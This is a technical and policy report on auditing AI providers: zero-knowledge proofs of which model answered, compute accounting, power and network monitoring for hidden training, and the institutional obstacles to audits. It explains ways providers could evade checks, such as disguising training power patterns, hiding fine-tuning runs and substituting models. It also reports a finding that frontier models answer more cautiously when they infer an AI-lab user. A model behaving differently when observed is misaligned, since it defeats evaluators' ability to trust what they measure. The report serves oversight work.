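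| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s on one processor core | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | One H100 | About 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s with 24 threads | Help Net Security |

The NanoZK timings are the least certain. Its largest complete measurement was of a single layer one-sixth as wide as GPT-2's, which took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. The design lets separate machines prove different layers and lets an auditor recheck just one, but it is far from frontier scale. Checking a proof is projected to take much longer than running GPT-2, so the proof is useful only to someone who does not have the weights.

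Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it runs on newer hardware. Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software needs to read the same text. Writing text is slower than reading it, so the ratio for a long answer would probably be lower. For comparison, *Jolt Atlas* (2026) puts the overhead of general-purpose proof systems at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times.

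Xia and colleagues explain why a large overhead remains. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider also has to commit to every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights. For one text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion values.

No provider will accept this overhead on every answer, but providers could prove a random sample. Proving 299 requests of 1,024 tokens, enough for a 95% chance of catching substitution in 1% of requests, would take one GPU about 46 minutes at FlashProve's speed. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so 299 Sable proofs would cost about $19. Proofs would cost more for frontier models, particularly for agents that work through very long texts, but cost alone no longer rules them out for occasional audits.

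FlashProve is still a prototype. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in its code repository, and that Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its commercial Claude services.

### The proved model and the served model

Today's services use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding varies, but FlashProve and Sable prove the computations of an integer copy of the model. That copy is a slightly different model, so a provider that serves the original may be unable to prove answers it computed honestly.

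Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different most-probable token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a Wikipedia test set. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% and 88.6% for the original. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

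Small differences between two versions of a model matter when a proof requires every token to match. If the versions disagreed independently on 7% of tokens, a 100-token reply would match completely about once in 1,400 times. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point service matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. An honest provider running such a service would therefore fail nearly every check that required an exact match.

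The provider could solve this by serving the integer model to customers. Solberg built software that does this for Qwen2.5-32B. It generated text slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the model when handling one request, but at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32. Processing the 32 prompts took 2.7 times as long as with the 8-bit version. Safety evaluators would also have to test the integer model.

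A looser matching rule would let the provider keep its existing service but would also let some substitutes through. Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the integer copy because its random checks cover the original floating-point computation, within a tolerance. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song also points out a privacy problem with exact proofs of an integer copy. If honest rounding sometimes makes a proof impossible, each failure reveals something about the hidden activations.

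### Fine-tuning with VeriLoRA

Proving a training step is harder than proving an answer because the provider has to prove the backward pass and the weight update as well as the forward pass. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with about 10 million parameters.

VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues first called zkLoRA, does this for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. It covers only LoRA, a way of fine-tuning through a small added set of weights. For each large weight matrix W, these are two narrow matrices, B and A:

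W_new = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a typical width of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Because W stays fixed, the provider can commit to the base model once and reuse that commitment at every step. Making the commitment takes 156 to 554 seconds, depending on the model, according to Xia and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning would change W at every step, so the provider would have to commit to all the weights each time and prove how each one changed.

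Even with this shortcut, each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A newer system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove a step of 2,048 tokens on two to four GPUs, and can combine the steps into one certificate. At that speed, proving the hospital's 9-million-token fine-tuning job would take 20 to 40 hours. That could be acceptable for a medical model, although Xia and colleagues' comparison gives no model size for VFT.

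A provider cannot use VeriLoRA if it changes all the weights when it fine-tunes its own models. As with AFTUNE, the proof does not show how the provider made the base model or whether the training data was harmful.

### The proposal for frontier training

Training a frontier model from scratch takes far more computation than any of these systems can prove. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed proving only randomly chosen parts of the training run (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

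1. Before training, the provider publishes a hash covering the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer and add the results to a public chain.
3. A device controlled or trusted by the auditor hashes the traffic between servers. Without this independent record, the provider could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.
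4. The auditor signs the chain to freeze it, and only then reveals which step to check.
5. The provider reloads the weights from that step, runs it again, and proves in zero knowledge that randomly selected values match both the published hashes and the declared computation.

The proof would use the same 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic as the GPUs, so there would be no integer copy. The provider would run a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is a program that proves it has executed another program correctly. This virtual machine would have special components for floating-point operations.

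Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for a single-digit percentage of extra training cost. An earlier analysis they cite estimated that training would take about 500,000 times as much computation. Their new figure is mostly an estimate:

| Source of overhead | Estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training deterministic | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
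| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5% to 1.5% | Expected from better software; the current version adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated |

With the current hashing software, the total would be roughly 3% to 12%. None of these figures includes producing the proofs, and nobody has run the complete system. Large training runs often split each layer across several chips, and the settings that make the traffic between those chips deterministic currently cut its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to fix this bandwidth loss. The 13% to 50% slowdown in the ReplayAudit experiments is another reason to doubt the lower end of the estimate.

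Storage would also limit which training steps the auditor could check. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 GB, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps takes 81 TB. The auditor could check an older step only if the provider had kept more copies or could reconstruct that step exactly from an earlier one.

The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it excludes much of current frontier training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. A regulator could reasonably fund this work but should not write a rule that depends on it.

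### Proofs of evaluation scores

A provider can also prove how well a committed model did on a test. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe an early framework by South and co-authors that converts models from a common file format and attaches proofs to their evaluation results. It worked for several types of model, but the largest in their comparison had only about 250,000 parameters.

*zkLLMPoT* extends the idea to language models. The auditor and provider agree on how to calculate the score, and the provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions. The provider then runs the model and proves the score. It cannot train on the questions first, because the changed weights would not match the commitment. The method proves only how the finished model performs, despite the "PoT" (proof of training) in its name, so the amount of computation it needs does not depend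 on the length of the training run.

Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a 512-token test takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added the times, so a complete proof may take longer. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 test questions would take one GPU about 36 hours.

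The score can measure how well the model predicts a text, how much its performance differs between two groups, or the probability it assigns to a refusal. A high refusal probability is weaker evidence than a set of full conversations, particularly for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The provider sees the questions after committing to the weights, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. The double-blind pilot with Google kept its questions secret, which makes an enclave the better choice for reusable or dangerous tests.

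Unlike that pilot, a proof can link the tested model to the public service. If the company proves both the score and its customers' answers against the same commitment, they come from the same weights. Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could demand proof that a company serves only approved models. The regulator would have to check a proof for every answer or accept a statistical conclusion from a sample, and neither would support a completeness claim.

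## Looking for training and serving that was never declared

Even if the provider gives a valid proof for every run it declares, the proofs don't cover runs it leaves out. Random sampling can't find those runs, because the auditor samples from the provider's own list. Customers' receipts can expose some omissions, but nobody outside the company holds receipts for models that it trains or uses internally.

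The completeness claim is negative, since it holds that no other relevant run took place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford and partner institutions, Harack, Trager and colleagues explain why such claims are hard to support. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but needs a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one. Similarly, a company can introduce an auditor to the team that trained its latest model, but this does not show that it has no other team.

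One way to look for undeclared training and serving is to count something that every run needs and that exists in a known, limited quantity. If a company has 100 chips and an auditor can account for the work of 98, hidden runs can have used at most two. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that chips are easier to count than the alternatives, because electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. Chip supply is also concentrated. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*.

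### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues call this approach compute accounting. An audit could run as follows.

1. The auditor lists the provider's AI chips, including rented ones, and checks the list on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to confirm that none leave.
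2. Electricity meters on the servers record how many hours each chip was active. The auditor also estimates how much work a chip of that type can do in an hour.
3. The provider declares its workloads. The auditor calculates how many operations each one needed, reruns parts of a sample to check that the work was real, and converts the operations into chip-hours.
4. The auditor subtracts the declared chip-hours from the measured ones and investigates the remainder. Baker and colleagues would start by asking for clarification and could go as far as a temporary pause of the machines.

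The conversion in step 3 is the weak point:

chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software.

Suppose a provider declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 5.6 million at 50%. If the auditor assumes 40% and the provider's engineers reach 50%, the provider has 1.4 million chip-hours left for undeclared work, even though it described the run truthfully.

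Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a high estimate of utilisation. But if the auditor assumes 50% and an honest provider manages only 40%, a fifth of its chip-hours will look suspicious. They suggest that the verifier could help such a provider become more efficient. That is conceivable under a treaty, but it would be an unusual role for a state Attorney General.

An auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips use, or check that each workload has the expected power pattern. The first method has to allow for calculations that chips repeat during training to save memory. The second may fail if a provider can finish a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating the job's usual power pattern. With so many uncertainties, explaining 98% of a large provider's computing would be a very good result.

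### What fits inside a 2% error

Consider an invented data centre with 100,000 chips, each with the same peak speed as above. In 30 days it has 72 million chip-hours, so a 2% error leaves 1.44 million unexplained. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for

1.44 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

At six operations per weight per token, the provider could fine-tune a model with 405 billion weights on about 850 billion tokens. The hospital's job in the earlier example used 9 million tokens, so the provider could run about 95,000 jobs of that size.

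| Hidden training of a 405-billion-weight model | Chip-hours | Share of the month's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million tokens (the hospital's job) | 15 | 0.00002% |
| 1 billion tokens | about 1,700 | 0.002% |
| 850 billion tokens | 1.44 million | 2% |
| 4.1 trillion tokens (10²⁵ operations) | 6.9 million | 9.6% |

The unexplained hours also accumulate. In just under five months, they would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so an auditor should carry them forward from month to month.

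Hidden serving would also fit in the same hours. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so even at 10% utilisation those hours would be enough to produce about 640 billion tokens a month.

### Listening for training on the power supply

A power meter can also help an auditor look for training directly. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a meter outside the operator's control to detect this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of large training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

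The best disguise found was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

These results are encouraging for a cheap device, but they come from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows that monitors trained to recognize declared work can also miss hidden training, without warning, if it gets into their reference data.

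### The low-trust proposal of 2026

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that the total number of operations, or the split between training and inference, would reveal enough about covert use. Cankaya proposes capturing evidence of individual computations, under an agreement between rival states that don't trust each other's chips or software.

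1. Inspectors enclose a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, so that data can enter and leave only through known cables.
2. Optical splitters copy the traffic to a network tap, a simple device that hashes everything without interpreting it.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes. The provider keeps the data and a manifest stating which hashes belong to which workload.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the provider must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers on its own site.
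5. At least three groups of computers, from different supply chains, rerun the work. The provider trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the last. They release a short verdict only if they agree.

The provider fails if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If a rerun gives a different result, the two sides investigate, since the cause may be a technical fault.

Unlike a provider's own logs, the tap also records undeclared traffic. Ideally, the declared work would account for everything that leaves the enclosure, so secret serving would show up as traffic that no declared workload could reproduce.

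Cankaya considers a hypothetical fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day, and a version of the scheme that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of reruns. If 100 GPUs produced proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model and a day's checks found no cheating, the verifier could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of that day's requests, or almost 5 million, involved cheating.

Training is harder to catch this way, because a small job could run inside one enclosure and send out very little data. Catching it would require larger enclosures or taps on the much faster networks between the chips. Cankaya also suggests memory challenges, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests pieces of it with a deadline for each reply. A machine with a hidden model still in memory would not have room for all the data. Filling the fast memory of one group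 of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours.

| Part | State of development, according to Cankaya |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and traffic recorders | On sale; stock exchanges and telecoms companies use similar equipment |
| Taps that hash traffic at full speed | Mostly solved in research, but no known commercial product |
| Filters that strip hidden signals from traffic | A prototype on a programmable switch; the hardwired version needs building |
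| Exact reruns on different hardware | Shown for a 4-billion-parameter model, but not yet efficient |
| Isolated auditing computers | Precedents in nuclear arms control; the AI version needs building and testing |
| Memory challenges | Early experiments |
| Enclosures that block radio and power-line signals | Available for secure rooms, but not suited to mass production |
| Comparing declared work with hardware capacity | Research by others, not yet published |

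The draft offers least on compute accounting, the last row, which bears most directly on the completeness claim. The system also covers only data centres that inspectors know about. To find others, states would have to track chips from the factory onwards and rely on intelligence and whistleblowers.

### What the Oxford report considers feasible

Harack and colleagues recommend combining several layers of verification, because each has weaknesses that others can cover.

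| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Staff can describe projects missing from the records | Too unreliable to support an agreement alone | Comparatively soon |
| Software | Hash commitments and agreed test programs check data without exposing it | Depends on hardware that both sides trust | The cryptography exists; a neutral data centre to run the tests does not |
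| Hardware on the AI chip | The chip attests what it ran | Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it | Existing features now; new ones in several years |
| Hardware elsewhere, such as network devices | Commits to all traffic | Unknown cost and difficulty at scale | Possibly after several months of focused work |
| Inspection | Confirms that the equipment is as declared and stays that way | May reveal sensitive locations | Simple checks now, given access; standard methods need work |

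States can also use satellites and intelligence without anyone's cooperation. These can reveal a new data centre, but they can't reliably show what its chips are computing.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify.

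The estimate of several months for network devices looks optimistic given Cankaya's later list of missing parts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts also disagree about chip-based verification between states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgment that it can't be done. Regulators shouldn't write rules that depend on new chips arriving by a particular date.

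### What a domestic regulator needs

Many of these measures exist only because rival states won't accept each other's equipment. A domestic regulator can order a company to hand over documents, question its staff and fine it for false answers. It doesn't need a neutral data centre, three competing sets of computers or its own intelligence service. It can also accept attestation from a commercial chip maker, provided it guards against physical tampering.

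It does need a register of the provider's chips, regular accounting of their use, the right to inspect and a safe way for employees to report hidden projects. It should also require the provider to file, as the work happens, hashes of the logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips. Without measures like these, an auditor can't meet AAL-4's requirement to rule out material deception.

If the provider rents its chips, the cloud company's bills are a second record of chip-hours that the provider didn't write. The UN board describes a stronger arrangement, in which cloud companies check that a developer has notified the authorities before they supply it with large amounts of computing power. The board also warns that developers could avoid hardware checks by renting data centres in other jurisdictions. A regulator in Brussels would therefore need help from abroad, or a legal duty on the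 provider to account for its chips everywhere. The EU's access rules cover the infrastructure that hosts a model, but a provider could argue that they don't cover servers that it says run no relevant model.

Power meters and network taps are worth considering for domestic use if a regulator suspects deliberate concealment. Scher and Thiergart expect many of the treaty mechanisms to work for domestic rules too.

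### Why small fine-tuning runs are the hardest case

The hospital-sized job in the table would take one eight-chip server about two hours. An audit of the whole data centre could detect it only if the audit's error were below about one part in 4.7 million. The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues included small fine-tuning jobs in the background of both honest and dishonest data centres, so their method is designed not to flag such jobs.

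People are also less likely to notice a small fine-tuning run. It may need only a few employees, while a large AI project involves hundreds, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They expect it to support a rule that covers 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it. The remaining 10% is far more than an attacker needs to plant a backdoor.

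A regulator can make more progress by tracking the weights, since nobody can fine-tune a proprietary model without a copy of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the weights stay encrypted and only monitored chips can decrypt them, chip features and network taps might reveal even small uses. Each release of the decryption key would leave a record that an auditor could compare with the declared jobs. But the provider would have to give up sole control of the keys, and its researchers fine-tune models so often that a hidden run could pass as an ordinary experiment.

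Checks on the public service would limit the damage from a secretly tuned copy. If every public server had to attest a registered hash, the provider could not serve the copy to customers without breaking the attestation or registering the copy. If the provider used the copy only in-house, the regulator would have to rely mainly on records of access to the weights and on employees who knew about the copy.

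## Institutional obstacles to routine audits

So far, researchers have mostly applied these methods to models they could run themselves. Auditing a proprietary model every year would also require trained auditors, a way to pay them and a provider that gives them access. The industry is divided on whether this is feasible. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, while two technology trade associations asked the governor to veto it.

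### Auditors and auditing standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Writing for the trade association NetChoice, Bos argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. The law also defines no audit method and sets up no system for certifying auditors. Bos concluded that developers would have to hire auditors who do not exist or risk a fine of up to $3 million. Another trade association, CCIA, objected on much the same grounds in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to.

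The trade associations are right about the standards. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) also found that nobody had settled what a rigorous audit involves. But auditors would have a starting point in ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than financial accounts, as BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. The standard sets out who does what in such a check, but it does not specify what to measure in an AI model or what result is good enough.

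Several organisations are working on parts of that content:

- The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, AVERI and five other groups founded in December 2025, has a first standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers matters such as conflicts of interest, the auditor's freedom to choose methods, and limits on access and publication.
- The US standards agency NIST is updating its voluntary risk management framework of 2023. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes this as the only generally recognised framework of its kind.
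- California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", a voluntary credential for AI auditors, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

AEF-1 and the NIST framework deal mainly with conduct and process, so an auditor would still have to decide how many answers to recompute and what numerical tolerance to accept. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Such guidance may be the quickest way to settle these questions before the first audits in 2028.

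In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), Malackowski and Malackowski compare the likely auditors. They founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a larger market. The table combines their assessment with that of Brundage and colleagues.

| Possible auditor | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Experience of auditing companies against their stated controls | A method that includes frontier-model expertise |
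| Specialised evaluation groups | Technical depth | Experience of certifying compliance; sometimes distance from the providers |
| Government institutes | Technical staff, over 100 of them at the UK's AI Security Institute | A habit of publishing their assessments |
| University researchers | Many of the necessary technical skills | Audit training |

Malackowski and Malackowski think the Illinois Act rules out evaluation groups that have research relationships with the companies they would audit. That reading seems too strict. The Act bans a "financial interest", which certainly includes shares but might not include an unpaid collaboration. Free use of a provider's models, which some evaluators accept, is harder to classify.

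Qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Checking a model's identity is a narrower task that a few specialists in attestation and numerical error could probably do. Only a handful of companies would need an Illinois audit at first, and Brundage and colleagues think the existing talent could cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels.

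Some potential auditors may decline the work because they could be sued. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor has far less money than the company it audits, and that the company might sue over a finding that hurt its share price. An auditor who reported model substitution because of a false alarm would be especially vulnerable to a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

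California is building a register of auditors. From 2029, a law will prohibit unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An executive order moved the deadline for opening the register to 2027. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements because their profession already regulates them, which gives accounting firms an early advantage.

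The best reply to the trade associations is that professions often form after a law creates demand for them. Malackowski and Malackowski cite the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which led to a profession of independent auditors. But they also say that people generally learn to measure a new technology before a profession forms around it, which partly supports CCIA's request for a study. Much of the measuring needed for identity claims is already possible. An auditor can check whether a hash matches, or count how many of 299 recomputed answers fell outside a stated tolerance. Illinois auditors could begin with these checks while the standards for judging catastrophic risk develop.

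### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as loose and very uncertain.

Bos argued that compliance costs would burden startups and smaller companies most. The Illinois audit duty applies only to developers with revenues above $500 million, so an AAL-1 audit would cost the smallest covered developer at most 0.12% of its annual revenue, and a $5 million audit would cost it 1%. A young company might still worry about reaching the threshold, but Bos gave no figures for this effect.

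The low fines are a more serious problem. An audit at the highest levels could cost more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois. A developer that considered only the money would buy the cheapest audit that met the wording of the law.

The estimates also seem to leave out changes to the provider's own systems, which could cost far more than the auditor's fee. For example, a provider that spends $1 billion a year serving its models would need about $30 million of extra capacity if moving the whole service into secure enclaves cut its output by 3%. Recomputing a random sample costs much less, so a provider that objects to the price of attestation should expect a regulator to ask for recomputation instead.

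### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor if the payment does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this safeguard insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They note that similar arrangements led to "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

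Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to fund audits. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. A regulator could pay auditors from a common fund, or the industry could finance them through a levy. A levy of 0.1% on $500 million of revenue would raise $500,000, enough for an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one of these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

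An auditor can also depend too heavily on one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need total fees of about $7 million to $10 million to stay below those limits. A large accounting firm would easily have that much revenue, but a small evaluation group might not, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

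Auditors' personal ties raise similar problems, because many experts own shares in AI companies or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors. California's law is stricter about recent employees and bars auditors from assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. CalMatters' summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

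In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo warned that such evaluators would make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

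Technical evidence offers some protection against auditors becoming too friendly with the providers they audit. A second auditor with the same access could repeat a hash comparison or recompute the same sample, and should reach the same verdict within the tolerance. A regulator could have someone else repeat a few of these checks each year, without having to judge the first auditor's independence. Repeating checks would not help with matters of opinion, such as whether a safety framework is adequate.

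### Trade secrets and legal exposure

Providers reasonably fear leaks, because an auditor may see weights, training data, internal tools and descriptions of their security. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. An auditor who works for several competitors could also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

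Providers generally accept outside assessment on their own terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, presents outside assessment in a report on its members' practices as a complement to internal assessment, for use "where appropriate". Amodei's proposal goes further, because the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right defeats the purpose. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

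Auditors can inspect secrets without taking them away, which is the best reply to providers. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could give them an unfair advantage. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on the developers' premises. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that reach state officials from freedom-of-information requests. When even an inspection would reveal too much, the provider and auditor can use an enclave, as Google and AVERI did in the double-blind pilot.

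An identity audit also leaves less to redact than a safety assessment. Its main results are a registered hash, the number of answers checked and the number that failed, which reveal almost nothing about how the model works. In Illinois, a developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction, and it would struggle to justify hiding the number of failed checks.

An on-site audit may not show how a model behaves with ordinary customers. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models behaved somewhat differently depending on who they inferred the user was. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when they inferred that the user worked at an AI lab. An auditor using a staff account should therefore repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

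Providers also worry about lawsuits. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege. Helping regulators find problems is much of the point of an audit. The fear of litigation matters more, because it gives providers a reason not to create useful records. For example, customers who received the wrong model could use a log showing this as strong evidence in a lawsuit against the provider.

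California's new law modestly offsets these obstacles by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI model caused harm. Courts have yet to decide how much that helps a defendant. Auditors can also discourage companies from refusing access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they draw an adverse conclusion when a company denies access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

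### Requests that nobody kept

Recomputation depends on stored requests, but some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not store their requests. A hospital, for example, would likely want such a contract. Auditors have a similar interest when they test a model, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or view test questions and answers without the auditor's consent.

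There are several ways to check such a service, each with a cost to the audit.

| Approach | What the provider keeps | What the audit gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sample promptly, then delete | Full records for an hour or so | Investigating older answers |
| Let the customer keep the record | A hash of each record | A truly random sample, unless most customers cooperate |
| Send test requests from the auditor's own accounts | Nothing from customers | Evidence about any particular customer's answers |
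| Issue attested receipts | Nothing, if the customer keeps the receipt | Protection against a stolen chip key |

Checking answers soon after they are generated fits the hourly commitments that the recomputation scheme already uses. If a secure enclave recomputed the chosen answers and released only a verdict, no person would need to read a patient's notes. With 299 checks a day on a service that handles a million requests a day, the checker would process about 0.03% of them. But storing data for even an hour may break a provider's promise to keep nothing, so the provider might have to change its contracts.

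Customer-held records are better for investigating a specific answer months later. If the hospital doubted a summary from August, it could give the auditor its copy in October, and the auditor could use the provider's published hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. However, a complete record also includes the provider's added instructions and the model's hidden reasoning, which the provider does not want customers to read. The provider could encrypt those parts so that only an approved checking program in an enclave could open them, then give the hospital the encrypted file along with the answer.

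A regulator will probably need both prompt checks, which can estimate how often a service departs from the registered model, and customer-held records, which can settle individual complaints. Neither would help if the provider deleted everything after an hour and the customer kept nothing.

### Rules that delete logs and rules that preserve them

An audit log should account for every request, because a provider could hide substituted answers in any gap. Yet the European Commission can order a provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's own evaluators. If the provider responded by leaving those requests out of the log, a later auditor would have to trust the provider's account of what was missing.

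Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests in an hour, 200 of them from the Commission. The log omits the Commission's requests, so it should contain 9,800 entries. A provider that sent 100 customer requests to a cheaper model could omit those too, then claim that all 300 missing requests came from the Commission.

Both rules could hold if the log recorded that a request took place without recording its content or sender.

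1. Every sender, including the Commission, supplies a random number with its request.
2. The provider hashes the number together with the request, the answer and the random seed. It adds the hash to the log and returns a receipt.
3. For the Commission's requests, the provider then deletes everything except the hash.
4. An auditor later draws entries at random and asks the provider for the records behind them.
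5. If the provider says that an entry belongs to the Commission, the Commission checks the hash against its receipts and answers yes or no.

The log would contain all 10,000 entries, and the provider could not pass off a customer's request as the Commission's. The receipt should also give the Commission the seed, which it needs to recompute its own tests. EU law seems to allow this arrangement, because the Commission may disable logging only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Its decision could still permit logging hashes that reveal nothing about the evaluators.

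This arrangement protects the log but does not prevent benchmark evasion, which would require running the model in an enclave.

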